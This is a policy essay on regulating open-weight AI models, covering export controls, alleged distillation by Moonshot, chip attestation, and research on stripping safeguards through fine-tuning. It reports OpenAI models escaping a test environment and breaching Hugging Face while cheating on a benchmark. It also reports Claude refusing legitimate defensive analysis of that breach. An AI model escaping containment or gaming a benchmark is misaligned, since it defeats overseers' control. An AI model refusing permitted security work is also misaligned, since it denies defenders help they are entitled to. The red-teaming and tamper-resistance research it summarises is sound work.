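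Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues against banning Chinese models by comparing them to electric cars. It says that punitive American tariffs raised prices and reduced choice at home, while Chinese manufacturers came to dominate markets elsewhere.

Limiting American releases would remove an alternative from the world market and probably push some foreign users toward Chinese models, but a ban on Chinese models would apply only to Americans and leave foreign users with the same choice as before. Download figures also overstate how much is at stake, because many people download models they never put into a product.

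A shift toward Chinese models would increase the danger of misuse only if those models were less safe than the alternatives, and some evidence suggests they are. CNAS (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model complied with every request US government testers made for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all. CNAS sees this as a reason to worry about American firms adopting Chinese models, but supporters of open models can use the same result to argue for more American releases. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer open models a national priority. However, a determined attacker could remove the safeguards from any open model, including an American one.

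China's policy complicates the sovereignty argument. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. The controls would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through a hosted service. Technology already released as open source would be exempt. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri, discusses the draft's implications for AI sovereignty and interprets it as a sign that Beijing's long support for open weights may be changing.

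Cheung and Wang (2026) had already described such a change in August, in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. In their account, China is moving toward releasing basic capabilities freely, reviewing frontier ones for security and restricting the most sensitive models to domestic use.

A ministry that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, but it has no guarantee of getting the next version, and the old one may be far behind within a year or two. According to Lawfare, Ethiopia needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to regain its position in a telecommunications network it had come to depend on. Open weights therefore protect a country's sovereignty best when several countries publish good models, and American restrictions would reduce that choice at a time when China may also be reducing it.

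### What stronger defences would involve

Even if attackers get capable models, governments can make their attacks less likely to work. For cyberattacks, the most direct measure is to find and repair software flaws before attackers can use them. Anthropic's Mythos model discovered hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser alone. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition to build AI systems that find and repair such flaws, and released the tools as open source. But a patch protects only the people who install it. A hospital may wait months because it can't easily take old equipment out of service, and in the meantime attackers can study the patch to learn what the flaw was.

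Biological defence relies more on controlling physical materials. A person who wants to build a virus from a digital sequence may need to order pieces of its DNA from a commercial supplier. The supplier can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins and, if there is a match, check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily. An attacker might use a supplier that does not screen, split the order among several suppliers or make the DNA on a laboratory machine. Screening therefore works best when the law requires it of every supplier and covers the machines too. Screening would not stop someone who grows a pathogen from a natural sample.

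Defenders also need models that will help them. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face first turned to Claude models to analyse the attack, but Brookings recounts that the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an exploit like launching one. Hugging Face then got useful help from a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that it could run itself.

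This is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct legitimate defenders, though it is a single case and the intruders were also closed models. Developers of closed models could approve trusted security teams in advance and relax the safeguards for them, but that would help large companies with security departments more than small businesses that don't think about the matter until someone attacks them. Truth on the Market also argues that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, whereas small open models could cheaply detect phishing messages and review system logs.

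Incident response limits the damage once an attack has begun. Responders disconnect infected machines, work out how the intruder got in and restore data from backups. Public health agencies similarly detect outbreaks, trace contacts and distribute treatments. Investigators can also look for the person responsible. The industry letter favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms," and criminal penalties fit that principle because they do not restrict lawful users. But they deter only people who think police could find them.

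Supporters of open models seldom explain who would pay for all this. The industry letter asks the government to give researchers and start-ups more computing power and to invest in shared data and evaluation tools, but it proposes no budget for patching or biological defence. The costs would probably fall roughly as follows:

| Measure | Misuse it addresses | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
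| Finding and patching flaws | Cyberattacks that exploit those flaws | Companies for their own software; governments or large users for software that volunteers maintain |
| Screening DNA orders | Building a pathogen or toxin from synthetic DNA | DNA suppliers and their customers; governments for shared databases |
| Models for defenders | Phishing, malware and intrusions | The organisations that use them, with subsidies for hospitals and small public bodies |
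| Incident response | Attacks and outbreaks already under way | Victims and insurers for cyberattacks; governments for public services and epidemics |
| Investigation and prosecution | Crimes whose perpetrators police can identify | Taxpayers |

The developer that published the weights would bear few of these costs. Gomes would shift some of them to commercial distributors of open models by making them liable for foreseeable harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive already takes a similar approach by treating software as a product, but it exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity. A government could also charge the largest developers a levy, although it would struggle to collect one from a foreign laboratory.

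### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter three days after its publication. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. But he rejected the assumption that broad access to capable models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

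His main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines. Giving every laboratory the same model would not remove the need to manufacture vaccines and deliver them to billions of people.

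Supporters of open models can reply that DNA screening might stop an attacker before a vaccine is needed. That is a reasonable answer for attacks that depend on ordered DNA, but less so for attacks that use the widely available materials that worry Amodei. The letter doesn't address this problem, since its examples of defence are all about cybersecurity. The argument is stronger there, because a software company can sometimes distribute a patch within days. Judging whether attackers or defenders gain more overall requires evidence about particular kinds of attack.

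Both sides have money at stake. NVIDIA sells more chips when more companies run models, while Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face build or distribute open models. Restrictions on open competitors could help Anthropic and OpenAI keep their prices up. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies.

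These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they do not show which claims are true. Some positions also conflict with these interests. OpenAI signed the letter, and Anthropic opposes a ban that would remove cheap Chinese competitors from its home market. Academic researchers have their own interest in keeping access to Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing it would be a "big problem for doing research."

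Amodei and the signatories both oppose a ban, but they disagree mainly about what should happen before release. The signatories support evaluation but want protections to come after harm has been demonstrated, whereas Amodei wants mandatory testing before a model is released. Waiting for harm is much riskier with open weights than with most software, because nobody can recall the copies.

Stronger defences are compatible with duties on developers before release, and Özcan and colleagues recommend both technical safeguards and investment in society's preparedness. For example, a developer could use a new model to search widely used software for flaws, give the maintainers time to fix them, and only then publish the weights.

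## The case for controlling chips and large-scale copying

A Chinese laboratory can ignore an American testing rule and publish its weights on a Chinese host, but it still needs many chips to train an advanced model. It can reduce the computing it needs somewhat by training on a better model's answers, and most of the best models run on services that American companies control. Supporters of this approach want governments to limit access to both the chips and the answers. Governments would not need the laboratory's cooperation or any power over the people who later download and modify its models.

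The approach has some support even among Anthropic's critics. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, questions the company's motives but concludes that access to computing power is the only thing a government can realistically control.

### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei set out the case in July 2026, in Anthropic's reply to the industry letter. His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. The danger is the same whether or not the weights are public. The most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the army and security services.

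His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He does not expect the attackers to be legitimate American businesses, so he thinks forbidding those businesses to use Chinese models would not stop the attacks. A ban would therefore address neither fear, though it would protect American AI companies from competition.

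Amodei's alternative relies on scaling laws, the pattern that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data. China can produce only a limited number of advanced chips. Amodei concludes that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that the United States should therefore refuse to sell it powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and should act against smuggling. He expects this to help with misuse too, because it would hamper the training of models that American law cannot reach.

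Distillation partly defeats these controls. It takes much less computing than training a model from scratch, so a lab can build a better model than its chips would ordinarily allow. Amodei does not believe distillation can let China catch up with the United States, but he thinks it can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the American ones. He therefore wants governments to deter large-scale distillation, in addition to controlling chips and requiring safety testing.

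### What distillation copies

Someone who copies a model's weights gets the whole model, including abilities nobody has noticed yet. A laboratory that distils the model gets only text from it, so it still needs its own model to train, chips to train it on, and enough well-chosen questions to draw out the abilities it wants. It can train its own model to imitate the original's answers, or to score higher when the original grades its attempts.

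The most valuable text is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by Xu (许超), describes a test in which Anthropic distilled its own Claude Opus 4.8. A student model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes a student worse, but a student may still learn a good deal from summaries.

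A student model does not inherit the safeguards that its teacher's developer built. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), distillation can also help a student gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected answers contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over between fields. A filter that blocks only dangerous questions would not prevent this.

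### The allegation against Moonshot

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. He said the company had an internal platform for large-scale distillation and switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with NVIDIA's GB300 chips, which the United States does not allow to be sold to Chinese companies, and had used more of them in Thailand (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*).

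Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs were used to develop K3. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several researchers made the same objection, and that some credited K3's performance to Moonshot's technical innovations.

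Moonshot employee Randy Xia answered with a joke about the dates. *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), quotes Xia as saying that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days. Xia's count leaves out the time before the June export controls took Fable offline, when Moonshot could already have started. Even so, the interval was short for a project of this size.

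China's commerce ministry also denied the allegation. It said the accusations lacked any evidence and were a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translation published by CSET).

Anthropic published more detailed evidence in September, but most of it concerned its Opus models. It attributed more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Moonshot. It said that in one ten-day period, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of them for training. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had attributed 3.4 million earlier exchanges to Moonshot, partly because data attached to the requests matched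 the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Xia's joke does not rebut these accusations, because Moonshot had been using Claude for months before K3's launch. But the evidence comes from a competitor's records, which outsiders cannot check. It is fairly strong evidence that Moonshot trained models on Claude's answers, but much weaker evidence that Fable in particular was used to train K3. Nobody has shown publicly how much of K3's ability came from distillation.

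Moonshot was not the largest user of this method, by Anthropic's count:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

### Defences against distillation

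Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so these laboratories mostly reached it through resellers that open accounts with false identities and stolen payment details. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic closed. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and ban them all together. It also asks suspicious customers to prove their identity, uses automated classifiers to block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and shows customers only a summary of that reasoning.

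Another measure stops customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to trick the model into revealing its reasoning. It first applied only to new Claude API accounts, but Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* extends it to all API accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the new methods have cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. A cut of that size in the exchanges from Alibaba's campaign would still leave between 1.5 and 15 million, compared with a total of 16 million for the three campaigns that Anthropic exposed in February.

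The defences also cost money, because distillers are paying customers. Xu reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing them, and that some honest developers have had to change their software. A company that does nothing avoids both problems and may gain the customers Anthropic turns away. Zhipu, for example, tried to distil Fable's hacking abilities, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which its staff considered less well protected. Defences can evidently stop a distiller from using a particular model, but the capability will still spread unless every leading developer has them.

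This is a good argument for a legal duty on all those developers. Private lawsuits are a poor substitute. Mishcon de Reya considers breach of contract the best legal claim against a distiller in most cases, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. The Chinese company SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it may never have accepted Anthropic's terms for that material.

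Congress has so far considered milder measures. A bill described in CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) would provide guidance for companies. Zhou reports that a section of the Senate's proposed defence bill would stop the Pentagon from using models by Moonshot and other named Chinese companies, or models that others had substantially distilled from those. This would reduce these companies' sales but not prevent them from distilling American models.

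No American sanction for distillation appears to have followed. In mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to put the laboratories on the Entity List and Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Later that month the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the list, including a subsidiary of Alibaba but not Moonshot. Its reason was the risk that they would divert advanced chips, not distillation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the department did not say that any of them had done so.

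### Controls built into chips

Export rules apply when a company sells a chip, but the buyer may later move it or rent it to someone else. Some proposals would therefore have the chip itself provide evidence of where it is or how it is being used.

Location checks are the simplest. The manufacturer stores a secret cryptographic key in each chip. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds sets a limit on the distance:

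300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

If a chip replies quickly enough to a server in Singapore, it cannot be in mainland China. A slower reply proves little, since ordinary network delay could explain it. Thailand is closer to China, so a check there would need a faster reply or a better-placed server.

The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations. It was still before Congress in late April, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Location checks could work on existing chips that contain a suitable key, but they would reveal only that a chip had moved. If Moonshot rented GB300s in a Thai data centre, as Kratsios alleged, those chips would have passed the check.

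Remote attestation could reveal more. When a machine starts a job, a protected part of the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs a report containing it. An outsider can then compare the fingerprint with those of approved programs. Cloud customers can already use a version of this on some AI chips to confirm that nobody has tampered with their machines. A regulator could in principle use it to confirm that a data centre was running an approved model with its filters switched on. If the report included a fingerprint of the weights, it could also show that someone had changed them, but not whether the change was dangerous.

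Gomes would go further, with chips that record training runs and limit how much computing anyone can do without attestation. One such design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), would attach a secure processor to the chip to check whether a job follows agreed rules. This could let a government detect a large secret training run, and perhaps stop it. This design is much less mature than a location check, because manufacturers would have to build and sell new hardware, and governments would have to agree on the rules and on who could read the records. Gomes acknowledges problems with older chips, very large-scale attestation and civil liberties. A chip's owner would also have the time and privacy to attack it physically.

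### Smuggling, rented chips and efficiency

Chip controls have reduced China's access to computing without cutting it off. China has about a fifth as much AI supercomputer performance as the United States, according to the best available estimate, which comes from 2025 data by the research group Epoch AI. The estimate counts machines by the country they are in, so it probably leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

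Smugglers make up some of the difference. The $160 million network that American investigators broke up used falsified shipping papers to hide where its chips were going. Enforcement can also be slow. According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), American authorities began investigating the Singapore company Megaspeed in 2024, and NVIDIA stopped selling to it in June 2025. The Commerce Department did not add it to the export blacklist until 17 months after that.

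A Chinese company can often avoid smuggling by renting chips in another country. The November chip rule is meant to close this route for large users. Moonshot forecast that losing overseas computing would double the time between its major releases, which suggests that the route matters. Chatham House notes that the Trump administration also weakened US policy by relaxing controls on some advanced chips, including NVIDIA's H200, in return for a 25% tariff, while Congress was trying to tighten them.

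Chatham House's main objection is that computing power matters less than it used to, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. DeepSeek built a highly competitive model despite the controls, and the article credits better use of memory and synthetic training data. This is a serious problem for Amodei's claim that China "cannot" overtake the United States without American chips. Scaling laws predict what more computing power will achieve with a given method, so a laboratory with a better method could beat a rival with more computing power.

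Such a lead would be hard to keep, however. American laboratories can adopt the same methods, especially when Chinese laboratories publish them, and apply them with about five times as much computing power. Efficiency gains make any given level of ability easier to reach, but having more chips is still an advantage.

Critics can cite K3 as proof that controls have failed, but it is also consistent with Anthropic's argument in February that Chinese laboratories' apparently rapid progress depended in significant part on distilling American models, and that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. If the new defences against distillation hold across the industry and Chinese models fall further behind, Anthropic was probably right. If the defences hold but the gap stays the same, distillation mattered less than Anthropic claimed.

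### Models that are already public

Chip controls can slow the training of a successor to K3, but they do very little about K3 itself, because anyone who already has enough chips can run it. Amodei himself expects chip controls to reduce misuse only indirectly.

They are even less useful against modification. At 40% of their top speed, 128 NVIDIA H100s, about a sixth of the November rule's threshold, could finish the earlier example of fine-tuning on 10 million tokens in about eight minutes. Many changes need far less training. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues, who compromised a hosted model's safety training with ten examples for under $0.20. A chip that recorded only large training runs would miss such a job.

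Chip controls may even encourage the releases that worry supporters of restrictions. Kyle Chan observed that the controls make publishing weights more attractive to Chinese laboratories. A government could slow a foreign laboratory's progress but also lead it to release more models that anyone can modify.

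## Whether safeguards and safety tests survive modification

The case for regulating original developers rests partly on the safeguards they build into a model and the tests they run before release. If a modifier can cheaply undo the safeguards, and the test results do not hold for the modified version, a duty on the developer of an open-weight model protects the public mainly by influencing whether the developer publishes the weights.

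Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses usually still has the knowledge needed to answer. Downstream modifiers can remove the refusals with very little training. Teaching a model something it never learned takes more training, and the most promising attempts at lasting protection rely on this difference.

### Trained refusals

Researchers showed in 2023 that trained refusals are easy to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises the main experiments. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues needed only about 100 examples to undo safety training. Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through its developer's own fine-tuning service.

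The problem persists in newer models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra protection against tampering, with up to 40 attempts for each pairing of attack and model. It scored the results from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied with harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that complies but produces nonsense is of little use to a criminal. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

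Most of these models had up to 8 billion parameters, but larger models were not obviously more resistant. In preliminary tests with a narrower set of attacks, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safeguards, though much less. One Llama model averaged 0.35 after such fine-tuning and 0.85 after deliberate attacks.

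Most people who want a model without refusals can download one. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had intentionally removed the safeguards between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run on ordinary hardware. Modifiers published about 89 such originals a month until a tool that automated the work came out in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterward. New models are also modified quickly. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), whose title uses a slang term for removing refusals, found that altered versions were already public for nine of the ten base models it studied.

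An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), used a different method and found 11,598 models of this kind on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The site had flagged only about 17% of them under its content policy.

These counts are rough because 10a Labs used an AI model to classify the files and did not have people check its accuracy. They also measure the supply of modified models rather than the harm they cause. Of 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models, 10a Labs classified a quarter as explicitly malicious. Many of the others were general chatbots or tools for processing documents. Still, the counts show that a regulator cannot treat the removal of refusals as a rare act by skilled attackers. Removing refusals also takes far less computing power than the EU's one-third threshold for modifiers.

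### Safeguards outside the weights

A company that runs a model for customers can add safeguards that do not depend on the model's behaviour, such as identity checks and separate filters on its answers. Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to govern a model while people are using it in *Beyond Training*. For 15 of them, a major provider already uses the underlying technology in its products. A regulator could therefore demand many of these measures soon, although a commercial product may not be reliable enough to prove compliance.

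Ansari then rated each measure against adversaries with different roles and resources. Thirteen of the 20 were adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, but only three were adequate against a user with a state's resources. None was adequate when a state itself ran the model, because nearly all of them depend on the platform operator's cooperation.

Fine-tuning defeats the parts of these measures that sit inside the model, such as its learned refusals, but parts that the provider runs separately can survive. Ansari's ratings for filters, tool restrictions and shutdown procedures leave out those separate parts, so they probably understate what a careful provider could achieve. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second person checked seven of them and agreed on five.

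| Safeguard | On the modifier's own machines | On a service run by somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the weights | The modifier can undo them | A customer may undo them by fine-tuning, but the provider can test the new version and delete it |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Lasts until the modifier supplies the knowledge | The provider can also inspect training examples and restrict searches |
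| Separate filter on questions and answers | Works only if the modifier leaves it on | Keeps working after the weights change |
| Identity checks, usage records and rate limits | None | Keep working |
| Suspension of the user | Impossible | Possible |

The outer safeguards depend on who runs the model, even when its weights are public. A cloud company that offers Kimi K3 can filter the model's answers and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. Few people own enough chips to run K3 themselves, so requiring cloud companies to apply these safeguards could cover much of its use. The requirement would cover far less of the use of small models, which make up a large share of the altered versions online. Of the altered versions 10a Labs found, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

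### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Some developers remove documents containing dangerous information from the training data so that the model does not learn it. The aim is to leave little dangerous information for an attacker to extract after getting past the model's refusals.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this on several 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. A first filter searched every document for keywords related to biological threats. Documents with at least two keywords went to a small AI classifier, which separated the dangerous ones from ordinary biology. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the first filter flagged, more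 than 8% of the main training set.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons, and just as well on unrelated subjects. They also withstood attempts to teach them this biology for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after the main training could withstand.

That is the best published result for an open-weight safeguard, but the attack it withstood was cheap. The estimate of training compute used earlier for the EU's threshold gives:

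6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) = 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

One NVIDIA H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs that many operations in under nine hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the computing would cost about $26. Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding hundreds of millions of tokens of suitable text may be harder, but they say it is unclear how much that would hinder an attacker.

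An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, helped prevent this. But none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. A model that knows nothing about a field may still be worse at finding and judging sources, like a human novice, though Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

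Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that it can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field, but does not durably prevent toxic language or remove knowledge of some narrower scientific topics. Hacking is especially hard to address this way because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers.

OpenAI's results from filtering were less encouraging. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that the company roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. The model showed no clear difference in biology from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but was trained without this cut. This is weak evidence against thorough filtering, since a model can learn a great deal from half a dataset. But it does show that a regulator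 should not accept a developer's claim to have "filtered the data" without a test of the model's remaining knowledge.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also leave the knowledge in the model and try to make the safeguards hard to undo. In one version of this approach, they simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights so that later harmful fine-tuning is less effective.

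Defences meant to survive modification have done poorly in outside tests. Hossain and colleagues found that one of them, TAR, lowered a Llama model's worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the general knowledge test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. The team also tested seven defences on three models each, and none withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful.

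The defences did better against weak attacks. When the researchers limited the attack to 64 training steps and made only 2% of the examples harmful, a carefully tuned defence cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the tuned defences left every score at 0.82 or higher. Such defences might therefore help with accidental damage, or on a hosted fine-tuning service that limits what customers can do, but they offer little protection against somebody who has the weights and can keep training.

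*A Few Steps Further* (2026) similarly reports that defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues. It sensibly counts a defence as successful if the attacker fails to get a model that both complies with harmful requests and remains capable. A defence can therefore succeed by making the model break down whenever someone trains it to be harmful.

Developers often test these defences too gently. According to Casper and colleagues, developers commonly report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples or steps, but the best result when other researchers run the tests is several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues report a much higher figure of 10,000 steps for their filtered models, but they built those models themselves.

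Whether a safeguard appears to survive modification depends heavily on the assumed attacker, as *Gradient Immunity* (2026) illustrates. It proposes that a developer lock a small, safety-critical part of the weights, for example by encryption, and leave the rest open to fine-tuning. The evaluation excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the locked part, on the grounds that this would require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That may be true, but a regulator would need to know how large the difference is.

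### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable modules

A developer that filters virology out of its training data gets a model that is safer to publish, but a vaccine laboratory may need one that knows virology. Training both from scratch would be very expensive.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that produces a model with sensitive knowledge and a version without it in one training run. The work comes mainly from AE Studio and Anthropic. GRAM adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. On virology papers, for example, training always updates the virology module but updates the shared part of the model only some of the time. Much of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer can later switch the module off. It can also delete the module before publishing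 the weights, and offer the complete model to approved customers as a hosted service.

The researchers measured what remained with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to predict a subject equally well ÷ its full training

A ratio of 1 means the new model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model that trained on everything. A ratio of 0.6 means it does only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. The developer aims for a ratio near 1 on subjects it wants to keep and as low as possible on the rest.

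In a small experiment with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it kept, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. In tests of 800-million-parameter models on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, GRAM again roughly matched filtering, with one training run instead of five.

GRAM clearly outperformed filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. Its ratio on the subjects it was supposed to lose was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. With filtering, the whole model trains on the unlabelled virology papers, while with GRAM much of what the model learns from them seems to end up in the virology module. This matters because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

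Even 0.60 is well above zero. Roland and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining ability in small models is a general grasp of language, which helps with any subject. As they increased model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, ability in the removed subjects fell further behind and became harder to restore.

Their simulated attacker, however, had only about half a million tokens of text for each subject, about 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues allowed. Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary and expect one with more data or computing power to recover some of the lost ability. They measured how well the models predicted text, but did not test whether the models could help with a dangerous task or how later training to follow instructions would affect the separation. The method will not work well where dangerous and useful knowledge overlap heavily.

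*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments with related techniques on larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters. But the method adds removable parts to a finished model to catch unwanted behaviour from further training, so the experiments do not show that a large model can keep dangerous knowledge separate from the start.

### Worst-case testing

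Modifiers can remove refusals, so testing how often a model refuses reveals little about the danger of releasing it. In a worst-case test, the developer acts as an attacker would, fine-tuning its own model to be as dangerous as possible, and measures the result before deciding whether to release the model.

OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget that could exceed $1 million, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first produced a version that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's own advanced training methods to train versions to do as well as possible in biology and in hacking.

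The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it led on that one by a single point. On tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 model. Hacking performance barely improved, and neither o3 nor any version of the model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

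OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach its "High" level of capability in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI then published the weights.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their test. Their training sets were fairly small, they gave the model only simple tools, and they did not try restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A patient attacker might have done better. Still, this was a far more serious attempt to measure the risk than other developers had reported. In a paper first circulated in 2025, Casper and colleagues said they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had published results from adversarial fine-tuning done before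 release.

OpenAI also based its decision partly on a comparison with other open models, reasoning that gpt-oss added little to what they could already do. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call this baseline a moving target and object that OpenAI set the standard itself without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published similarly capable models without comparable tests. If developers judge each model only by how much danger it adds to the last one, a series of small increases can lead to a very dangerous model without any single release decision stopping it. Wallace and colleagues make the same point and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk.

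The baseline for comparison has already risen considerably. Kimi K3 came out less than a year after OpenAI's gpt-oss, and British and American government testers found that it could sometimes complete a 32-step network attack. The two models' hacking tests are not directly comparable, but a developer that used K3 as its baseline today could justify publishing a much more capable model than OpenAI could in 2025.

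### What a regulator can infer from a pass

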